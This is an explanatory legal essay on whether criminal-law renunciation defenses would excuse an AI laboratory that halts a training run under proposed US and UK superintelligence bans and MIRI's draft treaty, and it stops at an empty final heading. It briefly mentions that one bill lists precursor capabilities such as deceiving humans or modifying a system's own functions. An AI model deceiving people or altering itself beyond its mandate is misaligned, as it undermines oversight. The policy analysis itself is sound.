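# Abandonment and renunciation defenses for halting a frontier AI training run

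## Attempt, conspiracy and the proposed bans on superintelligence

Renunciation is a defense in criminal law, though not in every legal system, for people who start a crime and then stop. A person who has done enough to be guilty of attempting a crime is acquitted of the attempt if they voluntarily and permanently give up the criminal purpose before the crime is complete. A person who has agreed with others to commit a crime must also thwart the plan. When the charge is attempt, lawyers often call this defense "abandonment".

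The defense mostly arises in cases of robbery and violence. It now bears on AI because lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed making it a crime to develop superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Anyone drafting such a law would have to decide whether a laboratory and its executives are still guilty if the laboratory stops a training run, deletes the model or cancels the project. If stopping is a defense, they would also have to decide whether that gives laboratories a reason to stop late or lets them start at little legal risk. No ban of this kind appears to be in force anywhere, so the answers are hypothetical.

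### The legal terms

An attempt is the crime of trying to commit another crime and getting far enough for the law to punish the try. Buying a crowbar is preparation and forcing a window with it is attempted burglary, but legal systems draw the line between the two at different points. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have used as a basis for their own criminal codes, draws it early. Under the Code, a person is guilty of attempt once they have taken a *substantial step*, which means conduct that strongly confirms the criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim or scouting the place beforehand can qualify.

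Defining attempt to begin early lets the police step in before anyone gets hurt, but it also makes a person guilty while they can still change their mind. Without a renunciation defense, someone who has taken a substantial step toward a crime would stay guilty even if they turned back, and the Model Penal Code grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime.

Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing with others to commit a crime. In some systems the agreement is enough, while in others at least one conspirator must also act on it, though the act can be as ordinary as renting a van. The Code requires such an act unless the planned crime is among the most serious. So people usually become guilty of conspiracy before they become guilty of attempt. For example, two people planning a bank robbery can be guilty of conspiracy on Monday but not of attempt until Friday.

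Renunciation is an *affirmative defense*, which means the defendant has to raise it and can be acquitted even if the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. Under the Code, the defendant only has to offer some evidence of renunciation, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Some states instead require the defendant to prove it.

Attempt under the Code is, with some refinements, a crime of purpose, so a laboratory that honestly had no idea it was heading for a banned system does not need renunciation. It has a better defense, which is that it never had the criminal purpose. Renunciation is for a laboratory that would lose that argument. Pleading both is awkward, because the jury would hear that the company never intended to build the system and also that it abandoned its plan to build it.

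### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Engineers do not write the model's behavior line by line. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an automated process sets the values of hundreds of billions to trillions of *weights*, the numbers that, together with the model's code, make up a working model. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

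Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and gets a score, and the software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Engineers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model in mid-training, from which they can resume the run if a machine fails.

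A half-finished training run differs from a half-dug tunnel into a bank vault because each checkpoint is a model that someone can run, test, copy or train further. A laboratory that stops therefore still has most of what it has made and can resume where it left off.

It is also hard to know how close the laboratory has come to the crime. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they describe the models' inner workings as effectively opaque to human observers. Unlike a burglar, who knows whether he is inside the house, a laboratory has to run tests to find out how close it is, and those tests can be wrong in either direction.

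### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. They probably introduced it on September 23, when they unveiled the bill, not yet numbered, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gave September 3 as the date of introduction, but that day's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, still called the legislation "forthcoming". The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*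 (2026).

The bill's main provision is a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and its definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill text sets a higher bar, requiring that a system exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

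The words about easy modification are also missing from the later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They would matter a great deal to a laboratory with saved checkpoints, because under the early wording a model a few weeks of training short of the threshold might already be over it.

Stan reports that, alongside the ban, work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations would pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. According to MIRI, about 30 models were already past the 10^25 threshold in 2025, starting with GPT-4. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these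 characteristics as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what the two lawmakers call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that this means forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business.

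The one-page summary applies both penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. If "attempts" has its legal meaning, trying is an offense with the same maximum sentence as succeeding, and a laboratory that tried for 70 days and then stopped would still have tried. The phrase may only be loose wording for "violates". Sanders and Casar do not define attempt in the summary, and they mention no renunciation defense for someone who stops.

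Tom's Guide describes the prison terms differently, as applying to certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who *recklessly* violate the law, and adds that companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. Recklessness is easier to prove than purpose because it requires only that a person saw a serious risk and carried on regardless. If the bill uses that standard, a prosecutor might charge a laboratory that ignored a warning with the completed offense instead of attempt, provided that something the laboratory had already done counted as a violation.

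### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK Parliament in September 2026. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law. The text comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it had help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg.

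ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence. Sobel's version of the bill may differ in detail, but the definition that Pinsent Masons quote from it is nearly identical.

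An individual who develops such a system faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and if the offense continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. On conviction, the court must also order forfeiture of the weights, any partly trained models and every backup, and must normally order them destroyed.

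ControlAI's draft contains no attempt clause, but it hardly needs one, because English law already makes it a crime to attempt almost any offense serious enough to be tried by a jury. The bill's main offense also covers activities designed to develop a superintelligent system, which begin long before the system exists. The draft covers partners and employees too, since anyone who takes part in activities contributing to another person's offense counts as having committed it. A laboratory that stops would benefit mainly at sentencing, when the judge must take into account any steps the offender took to prevent or limit the risk, and any cooperation with the authorities. That could shorten a prison term or reduce a fine, but the conviction would stand.

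### The draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a proposed treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would bind states, starting with the United States and China and adding other countries as they join. According to MIRI's *Summary*, each state would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction work towards it. The treaty would also prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring, and the monitors could ask for data at particular checkpoints and pause a run that alarmed them.

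The sanctions MIRI describes fall mostly on states and illegal projects. They range from trade restrictions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military operations as a last resort. MIRI mentions no prison terms. Each country would have to create or empower its own agency to enforce the research restrictions, so any criminal offense, and any defense to it, would have to come from national law.

One provision of the treaty does deal with stopping. It requires a state that takes cyber or military action against a superintelligence project to end that action once the project ceases. The requirement applies regardless of why the project stopped or any blame for what it did before, though both matter in criminal law. The treaty is a long way from adoption, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

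### The example run

One set of facts and an imaginary law can show how the defense would apply. The law makes it a crime to create an AI system with a certain prohibited capability, and it defines attempt and conspiracy as the Model Penal Code does.

A company and a partner agree to train a model together for 100 days on rented chips in somebody else's data center. The company saves a checkpoint every day. On day 60 a test suggests that the model has the prohibited capability, but the run continues. By the time the company stops the run on day 70, it has 70 checkpoints.

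The imaginary law bans a kind of system and sets no limit on computing, because under such a limit anyone who stopped on day 70 would have stopped too late. A run of 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days, would reach MIRI's 10^24 limit at the end of day 1 and the American bill's 10^25 mark at the end of day 10.

If the company and its partner both set out to build a system of the banned kind, their agreement and the first rental payment are enough to make them guilty of conspiracy, before any training has happened. They are also guilty of attempt once they take a substantial step toward building it. Seventy days of costly computation on a model intended to have the capability is such a step on any reading, and the first day probably is too.

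The prosecution would have difficulty proving purpose. Up to day 60, the company can say that it wanted a strong commercial model and did not particularly want the banned capability. A prosecutor would build the case on the ten days for which the company kept training after it got the test result, and on what staff wrote to one another during that time. The company would reply that a single test proves little and that it spent the time checking. That reply might well succeed, because continuing despite a risk is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

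If it succeeds, there is no attempt and nothing to renounce. If it fails, and a jury would find that the company meant to build the banned system, the company is guilty of both attempt and conspiracy on day 70 unless stopping excuses it.

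## Which legal systems excuse a person who stops in time

If the executives stop the training run on day 70, they could go unpunished for the attempt under the Model Penal Code or German law. A US federal court or an English court would convict them, and the decision to stop could only shorten the sentence.

### The Model Penal Code

Section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code gives a defense to someone who "abandoned his effort to commit the crime or otherwise prevented its commission", provided the circumstances show a complete and voluntary renunciation of the criminal purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2020), a guide to federal law, reproduces the provision.

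The two halves of the quoted phrase cover different situations. Someone picking a lock can abandon the burglary by walking away, because it will not happen without him, but someone who has mailed a bomb has to get it back. A training run is more like the bomb, because the software keeps running until it finishes or a machine fails. An executive who merely walks away on day 70 has not abandoned the offense, because somebody has to halt the run.

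The renunciation must be voluntary, which rules out giving up even partly because of new circumstances that made the crime harder to commit or getting caught more likely. Circumstances are new if they did not exist, or were not apparent, when the person started. A company that has feared prosecution since day 1 can still renounce voluntarily, but one that stops because an inspector telephoned on day 69 probably cannot.

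The renunciation must also be complete, so a person who only postpones the crime or moves on to a similar target has no defense. Both requirements mainly serve to check good faith, according to the commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its version. The defense also covers only the person who renounces. If the partner in the example run argued for carrying on and the company overruled it, the company's defense would not protect the partner.

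Under the Code, a person is also guilty of attempt if he does something that would be the crime if the facts were as he believed, such as buying talcum powder he thinks is cocaine. The renunciation defense in Section 5.01(4) does not cover this kind of attempt. Suppose that on day 60 the company's managers believed the test result and thought they had already created the banned system. If the test was wrong, a prosecutor could argue that they had committed such an attempt, and that nothing they did on day 70 could undo it. That argument would be weaker if they had doubted the test.

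### State versions

The Congressional Research Service reports that state laws on attempt often depart from the Code and that "some" states recognize renunciation, but it does not give a number. Any count would depend on whether it included states where judges accept the defense without a statute and states whose statutes differ considerably from the Code.

Section 40.10 of New York's Penal Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Renunciation*, requires someone charged with attempt to have avoided the crime by giving up and, if that was not enough, by taking further steps that prevented it. The test of voluntariness, quoted in FindLaw's *Renunciation*, is stricter than the Model Penal Code's. Renunciation is not voluntary if the defendant gave up because he believed that the crime had become harder or that he or another participant had become more likely to get caught, so a false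 rumor of a raid could defeat the defense. New York also leaves out the Code's requirement that the risk or difficulty be new.

Attempt begins later in New York, where courts ask whether the defendant came dangerously near to completing the crime. A company with 30 days of training left could argue that it had not.

Tennessee's section 39-12-104 covers attempt, solicitation and conspiracy, and requires the defendant to have prevented the crime from succeeding. Arkansas has a similar condition for attempt. According to the text in PocketLaw's *Renunciation*, the defendant must abandon the effort "and by the abandonment" prevent the offense.

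Those words could cause trouble for an AI company, because nobody may ever know whether the last 30 days of training would have produced the banned system. If not, an Arkansas prosecutor could argue that stopping prevented nothing. The Code avoids this problem because abandoning the effort is enough.

In New Hampshire, fear of detection or of difficulty in completing the crime defeats the defense only if it substantially motivated the decision to stop, whereas under the Model Penal Code it need only be part of the motive. Minnesota does not list disqualifying reasons and requires only that the person stopped voluntarily and in good faith.

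Although the Code leaves the prosecution to disprove the defense, New York and Tennessee make the defendant prove it on the balance of probabilities. So does New Jersey, whose statute The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Abandonment" Defense to Criminal Attempt* quotes. (The Volokh Conspiracy is a blog written mostly by law professors.)

This could easily decide a case about a training run. If a jury thinks the managers were just as likely to have stopped out of conscience as because they had heard about an inspection, it should acquit them under the Code and convict them in New Jersey.

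### Federal courts in the United States

Federal law has no general crime of attempt. Congress instead writes attempt into individual statutes, including those for nearly all of the most common federal crimes. It leaves the details to the courts, which have declined to add a renunciation defense.

The leading decision is *United States v. Shelton* (1994), from the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in their areas. Mack Shelton planned to have an accomplice rob the head cashier of a clothing store and escape in her car. He gave the accomplice a pistol, checked that the car had an automatic transmission and went into the store briefly, then came out and drove off. Federal agents surrounded him. He testified that he had changed his mind as he pulled into the parking lot.

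The court held that withdrawal, abandonment and renunciation, "however characterized", are no defense to attempt. It reasoned that an attempt is complete once a person intends a crime and has taken a substantial step toward it, so someone who then withdraws from a robbery has still committed attempted robbery. The judges also doubted that a remote chance of acquittal would persuade anyone to stop.

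Shelton had relied on Tennessee's statute as well as the Code. If Tennessee had prosecuted him in its own courts, he could at least have raised the defense.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Young* (2010) followed *Shelton*. James Young, a school band director, arranged online to meet a 14-year-old girl, who was really an undercover police officer, at a motel for sex. When the motel declined his card and he could not get cash, he cancelled the room, then drove around looking for her until officers arrested him. He asked for a jury instruction modelled on section 5.01(4).

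The Eighth Circuit refused to allow abandonment as a defense to a completed attempt. It reasoned that attempt is a crime like any other and that nobody can abandon a crime once it is complete. The court relied partly on its earlier decision about robbers who entered a bank, lost their nerve and left without showing a gun. They were still guilty of entering a bank with intent to rob it, because that crime was complete once they were through the door.

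Later rulings have also rejected the defense. In *United States v. Larive* (2015), the Eighth Circuit allowed no abandonment defense for a man who had finished negotiating for sex with a girl and travelled to the meeting place, even though he then left. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the big American AI laboratories, held the same year that abandonment is no defense to an attempt that has gone "well beyond preparation". The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed *Shelton* in 2020, according to *Attempts*, a chapter of its model jury instructions with commentary updated to May 2026. The chapter still recommends giving juries no instruction on abandonment.

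Shelton and Young would probably both have failed under the Code. Shelton had only his own word as evidence, and he had led the agents on a high-speed chase. Young gave up the room because he could not pay for it. A company with board minutes recording why it stopped would be a far better test case. In a circuit with no ruling on the point, its lawyers could still ask for the defense, but they would be asking the court to disagree with every federal appeals court that has decided the question. As of 2022, the Volokh Conspiracy knew of no ruling from the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia.

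Defendants might do better to argue that no attempt ever happened. In *United States v. Joyce*, a 1982 case, a man flew to St. Louis with $22,000 to buy drugs and then refused to go through with it. The Eighth Circuit held that he had given up before taking a substantial step, so his reasons for refusing did not matter. In the 2020 case that reaffirmed *Shelton*, a man who wanted to join the Islamic State had collected his boarding passes at Cincinnati airport and was walking toward security. The Sixth Circuit held that he had taken a substantial step. A company that signed a lease for chips and then cancelled it might compare itself to the man in St. Louis, but a company that had already trained for 70 days could not.

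### The defense Congress did write

Congress has created a renunciation defense for one related crime, soliciting someone else to commit a violent felony (section 373 of the federal criminal code). The solicitor has a defense if he voluntarily and completely renounced his intent and prevented the crime (subsection (b), in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). He loses it if he postponed the crime or substituted another victim. Unlike the Model Penal Code, the subsection does not mention fear of getting caught.

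The defendant must prove all of this on the balance of probabilities. The Department of Justice's *Affirmative Defense to Solicitation*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, stresses that he must actually have prevented the crime, so trying hard is not enough.

The section would not help an AI company, because it covers only felonies that involve physical force. It might even hurt the company, because a judge could take it as a sign that Congress spells out this defense when it wants the defense to apply.

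In 1971 a national commission proposed a new federal criminal code that included a general crime of attempt and a renunciation defense much like the Model Penal Code's. Congress never enacted it, and the effort effectively ended in April 1982, when a motion to close debate failed in the Senate.

### Credit at sentencing

A federal defendant who stops can still ask for a shorter sentence. The federal Sentencing Guidelines assign each crime an offense level and combine it with the defendant's criminal record to recommend a range of months in prison. The judge must calculate the range but does not have to follow it.

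According to the Congressional Research Service, federal sentencing guideline 2X1.1 lowers the offense level by three for many attempts. For a first offender at level 30, that reduces the sentencing range from 97–121 months to 70–87 months. The reduction is not available to someone who had done everything he thought necessary to complete the crime, or who was about to do so when an arrest or similar event beyond his control interrupted him. It also does not apply to some terrorism, drug, assault and tampering offenses.

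An executive who freely stopped the example run on day 99 would qualify under the guideline, because nothing beyond the company's control interrupted it. An executive whose data center the police raided on day 20 would also qualify, because most of the work was still to do. Whether someone qualifies depends mostly on how much of the crime remained, so the guideline is a poor substitute for a renunciation defense.

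A judge can reduce a sentence by much more than three levels. In June 2022 Sophie Roske, whom prosecutors charged as Nicholas Roske, travelled from California to Maryland to kill Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. According to The Daily Record's *California resident sentenced for attempt to assassinate Justice Kavanaugh* (2025), a taxi dropped her outside his house just after 1 a.m. with a pistol, a knife and burglary tools. She noticed two deputy marshals and kept walking, took a phone call from her sister, then dialed 911 and reported herself.

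The Volokh Conspiracy considered what would follow if she had completely and voluntarily changed her mind. Under the Code she would have a defense to attempt, but under federal law, as other circuits have interpreted it, she would not. (Whether she did so voluntarily is debatable, given the marshals.)

Roske received 97 months in prison and lifetime supervision, though prosecutors had sought at least 30 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Nicholas Roske Sentenced to Over Eight Years in Prison for Attempted Murder*. TribLive reported that Judge Deborah Boardman said of Roske's plans, "The fact of the matter is she abandoned them". Boardman also cited Roske's mental health and clean record, according to Morse's *She got eight years for plotting to kill Kavanaugh. Prosecutors want more* (2026).

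The government appealed. In mid-October 2026 the two sides were still exchanging briefs, partly over the government's claim that Roske received leniency because of her gender identity, as Berg (2026) reported in *Would-Be Kavanaugh Assassin Slams Feds' Skewed Facts*. A change of mind can therefore take decades off a federal sentence, but the reduction depends on the judge, and prosecutors may fight it for years.

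### England and Wales

English law has no renunciation defense to attempt. Under section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty once they intend to commit an offense and do something "more than merely preparatory" to it. The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, advised against a withdrawal defense in its 1980 report on attempt, reasoning that a judge could allow for a change of heart when passing sentence.

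English law is less harsh than this suggests, because attempt begins later than under the Code. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man a yard from the door of a post office with an imitation gun and a threatening note. He said he had planned to rob it but had changed his mind. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone inside. Under the Code, he would probably have needed the renunciation defense to avoid conviction.

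A company in the middle of a training run is in a worse position than Campbell, who had not yet entered the post office. Training is how a company makes the banned system, so by day 70 it has already gone beyond preparation.

### Germany, China and the International Criminal Court

Germany's Criminal Code is more generous to people who stop. Under section 24, a person who voluntarily stops carrying out the offense or prevents its completion is not punished for the attempt. When several people take part, each must normally prevent the offense's completion to avoid punishment.

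If the offense would have failed anyway, serious and voluntary efforts to prevent it are enough. This provision suits AI development because a company that halted its run and did what it could to stop others from finishing it would not have to show that the remaining 30 days would have produced anything dangerous.

The German defense covers only the attempt, so the executives would remain liable for any other crime they had already completed, such as exceeding a limit on computing power. The company could face an administrative fine but not criminal prosecution, because German criminal law applies only to human beings.

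Article 23 of China's Criminal Law defines attempt as a crime that the offender has begun but fails to complete for reasons independent of their will. Someone who stops freely instead falls under Article 24, on discontinuation. The court must exempt them from punishment if they caused no damage, and must reduce their punishment if they did. Even when the court exempts someone, it can still record a finding of guilt. It is unclear what would count as damage from a training run that never produced the banned system.

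The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, not for building AI systems, so its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, is relevant here only as a model. Like Chinese law, Article 25(3)(f) of the statute defines attempt as a crime that failed because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions. It also adds a defense, in nearly the Code's words, for a person who abandons the effort or prevents the crime and has "completely and voluntarily" given up the criminal purpose. The article does not list motives that would disqualify someone from the defense.

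The rules of proof in these systems also favor the defendant more than those in New York or New Jersey. German judges must investigate the facts themselves, and if they cannot tell whether a defendant stopped voluntarily, they must give him the benefit of the doubt. The Rome Statute puts the burden of proving guilt on the prosecutor and forbids shifting it to the accused. In China the prosecution must also prove guilt, but Article 24 has no separate rule on who must prove that the offender stopped voluntarily.

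### The example run in each system

The table describes a hypothetical case in which each legal system has made it a crime to create the banned kind of AI, prosecutors can prove the company meant to create it, and the company stopped voluntarily and permanently on day 70. It covers attempt, not conspiracy.

| Legal system | Has an attempt occurred by day 70? | Effect of stopping | Who has to prove it |
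| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Penal Code | Yes | Acquittal | Company offers some evidence, then prosecution must disprove renunciation beyond a reasonable doubt |
| New York | Arguable, with 30 days left | Acquittal | Company, on the balance of probabilities |
| Tennessee | Yes | Acquittal if stopping prevented the crime | Company, on the balance of probabilities |
| US federal law | Yes | Conviction, perhaps with a shorter sentence for executives | No defense to prove |
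| England and Wales | Probably | Conviction, perhaps with a lighter sentence | No defense to prove |
| Germany | Probably | No punishment of executives for the attempt | Doubts favor the defendant |
| China | No, because stopping freely makes it a discontinued crime | No punishment if no damage, otherwise a reduced one | Prosecution proves guilt; no special rule on stopping |
| Rome Statute, if it covered the ban | No, if the executives stopped freely | No punishment of executives for the attempt | Prosecution |

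### A ban that does not mention renunciation

If a legislature passed a training ban that left out renunciation, the general criminal law would apply automatically, with very different results across jurisdictions. The law of attempt would cover the ban in all of them, but a defense for those who stop would be available only in places such as Germany or an American state that follows the Model Penal Code, and not in England.

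Neither defense would apply under US federal law. If Congress made it a crime to develop superintelligence and did not mention attempt, a company that tried and stopped would not be guilty of attempt, although prosecutors could still use the general federal conspiracy statute. If Congress added only the word "attempts", it would make attempt a crime without providing a defense for stopping. The Sanders and Casar bill may do this, judging by its one-page summary.

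An international ban would produce the same unevenness unless the treaty dealt with it. MIRI's draft leaves criminal law to each country, so if laboratories in Munich and London stopped identical runs on the same day, only the Munich executives would be excused from trial.

Congress could add a defense in a sentence or two. Section 373(b) is the obvious federal model, but it would need changing because a company that stopped on day 70 might be unable to prove that it had prevented anything. The Code's wording, under which abandoning the effort is enough, would work better.

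## When it is too late to renounce

Renunciation is a defense only while the crime is incomplete. Under the Model Penal Code, a man who breaks a car window, changes his mind and walks away has a defense to attempted theft. If he drives the car away, he is guilty of theft even if he regrets it and returns the car the next morning. Section 24 of Germany's Criminal Code and Article 24 of China's Criminal Law also apply only until the offense is complete.

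The point at which an AI laboratory can no longer renounce depends on which act completes the offense under the ban. The table shows how four possible bans would apply to the example run, assuming that the company meant to build the banned kind of system and that the run uses 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days.

| What the ban forbids | When the offense is complete | Is day 70 too late? |
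| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a banned system | When the model gains the capability, which is by day 60 if the test was right | Yes if the test was right, no if the model still lacked the capability on day 70 |
| Activities designed to create one | Day 1 at the latest | Yes |
| Training beyond 10^25 operations | Day 11 | Yes |
| Possessing the weights of a banned system | When the company saves the first checkpoint with the capability, which is by day 60 if the test was right | Yes if the test was right, and the offense continues while the company keeps the weights |

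### Four ways to word a ban

A ban on creating a system gives the company the most time to renounce, but the company cannot tell how much time it has. If the day-60 test was right, the company completed the crime at least ten days before it stopped training, and even the most generous legal systems would not excuse it.

The saved checkpoints make this worse for the company, because investigators can test them later. Suppose better tests exist by the time of the trial, and an expert uses them to find the capability in the checkpoint from day 45. If the company set out to build such a system, it succeeded on day 45 and could no longer renounce after that, though nobody had reason to think the system had the capability until 15 days later.

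A ban on activities designed to create such a system leaves almost no room for renunciation. It creates a *conduct offense*, which is complete once someone carries out the forbidden activity, whether or not anything comes of it. The first day of training is such an activity, and arguably so is preparing the data. A company could still be guilty of an attempt if, say, a power cut stopped it from starting, but it would have very little time to renounce before the offense was complete.

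The American bill could fall into either category. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. "Develop" can mean working on something, which would make the company guilty on day 1, or finishing it, which would make the company guilty only when the system exists. American courts sometimes resolve a serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when planning a training run. The federal ban on atomic weapons avoids the problem by separately prohibiting manufacturing a weapon, possessing one and participating in the development of one.

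A computing threshold has the advantage that a company can calculate in advance when it will cross it. If the company will pass 10^25 operations at the end of day 10, its own schedule for a run of 10^26 is good evidence that it intended to do so. If it freely and permanently stops on day 9, it has a defense to a charge of attempt in a state that follows the Code. By day 11 that defense is no longer available, even if the company deletes the model, because the offense is the computation.

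However, the threshold might move. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes the American bill, now numbered H.R. 10538, as having a rolling threshold for "advanced" AI that the head of the new department could adjust. If the department halved the threshold on day 7, the company would already be over the new limit. The Constitution forbids punishing the company for computation that was lawful when it took place, so the first seven days would be safe, but the company would have to stop immediately instead of having three more days to decide.

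Under a ban on possession, a company that stops training on day 70 but keeps its checkpoints continues to commit the offense for as long as it has a model with the capability. The Model Penal Code treats possession as a criminal act only if someone knowingly obtained the thing or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. A company surprised by the test result on day 60 would therefore have a short time to delete the model without liability, but a company that had been trying to get that result might not.

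Neither bill appears to ban possession itself. The American bill would prohibit developing, acquiring, deploying and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. Section 9 of ControlAI's draft for the UK makes it an offense to deploy or operate such a system, but not to possess one.

### Sections 7 and 10 of the British draft

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offense to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system. Facilitating includes work meant to materially improve certain "precursor skills", such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and designing weapons, where the AI system can do these things largely without human direction. A company can therefore commit the full offense while working on a model that nobody expects to be superintelligent, if the work is designed to help build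 one later.

In the example run, the company is guilty on day 1 and perhaps earlier. Showing that it had always intended to stop if a test came back positive would not help. Section 7 rules out any defense to the intentional offense based on voluntary commitments to limit the risk, and a company's own policy on when to halt training is such a commitment.

Under section 10, someone who continues the activity "is to be treated as committing the offence on each day". By the end of day 70 the company has committed the offense 70 times. Stopping prevents a 71st offense, but the company can't abandon the first 70 because each was complete on the day it happened. A driver who goes 70 days without insurance and then buys a policy is in the same position.

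Section 10's daily fines give a company that is already guilty some reason to stop, but they are small. At the maximum rate of 5% of daily turnover, 70 days of fines come to three and a half days' turnover, or just under 1% of a year's. Continuing to day 100 would add another 0.4%. From day 1, the court can already impose the main fine, which for a large company can reach 10% of annual turnover, and a life sentence for the executives. A prosecutor might argue that each day is a separate offense with its own 10% fine, but ControlAI would hardly have needed to add a daily fine if it had meant that.

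The daily count might not end on day 70 either. If the company halts the run but its researchers spend the next month studying the checkpoints to plan a better run, they are probably still engaged in activities designed to facilitate development.

The draft law would come into force three months after royal assent. A company with a training run in progress when the law passed would have one clear chance to avoid committing an offense under it, by ending the run before it took effect.

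These section numbers and details come from ControlAI's draft, and the bill that Alex Sobel presented on September 8 may differ in places. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not back the bill but has not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks.

### Recklessness

Section 7 also covers a company that never wanted a superintelligent system if it acted "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing one or helping to develop one. Section 8 of the draft requires that the risk was substantial and that the company ignored it or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work led to a material improvement in one of the precursor skills.

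Renunciation does not help this company, because the defense requires giving up a criminal purpose and the company did not have one. The company cannot be guilty of attempt either, because an attempt in English law requires an intention to commit the offense. It can therefore be guilty only of the completed offense.

The date of the test result is therefore crucial. The company may have had no particular reason for alarm before day 60, but it did afterwards, and under section 8 the court must consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. If a reasonable developer would have halted the run on day 60, the company was reckless from that point and must still answer for the ten days before it stopped on day 70.

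If the company had halted on day 60 and checked the result before doing anything else, it would probably have committed no offense of this kind. It would not need an abandonment or renunciation defense, because it would have behaved as a careful developer should. Stopping can therefore protect a company from liability for the reckless offense, but only if it stops promptly.

A policy of halting training after a bad test result also helps a company more here than it does against the intentional offense. The court must take into account any precautions beyond those the law requires, unless they were designed to manage the risks of superintelligence instead of preventing its development. A policy that stops training early is designed to prevent the development of superintelligence, but it would count against a company that ignored it for ten days.

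The draft does have a defense for individuals that might protect an engineer who resigned on day 60. The engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offense, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who first learned what the project was on day 60 and left at once could perhaps prove all this, but the executives who planned the project could not.

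### Section 14 and automated research

Section 14 of the draft punishes even earlier work. A person would commit an offense by intentionally engaging in activities that fit the description of a "precursor accelerant", a technological or scientific objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The government would list the accelerants in regulations and would have to include automated AI research and development.

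The draft defines this as enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "with material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. The research can be as routine as choosing a training method or designing an experiment.

Suppose that in the month before the example run, the company sets up AI agents and lets them work out how to train the model. It has then committed the section 14 offense before day 1, even if it then cancels the run. The maximum penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence.

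The prosecution does not have to prove that the company wanted superintelligence rather than, say, a cheaper customer service model. If the company did want superintelligence, giving up that goal on day 70 would be irrelevant to this charge. The draft counts each day of this offense separately too, so a company that halted its training run but left the agents working on other experiments would keep adding to the total.

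### When a laboratory wrongly thinks it has succeeded

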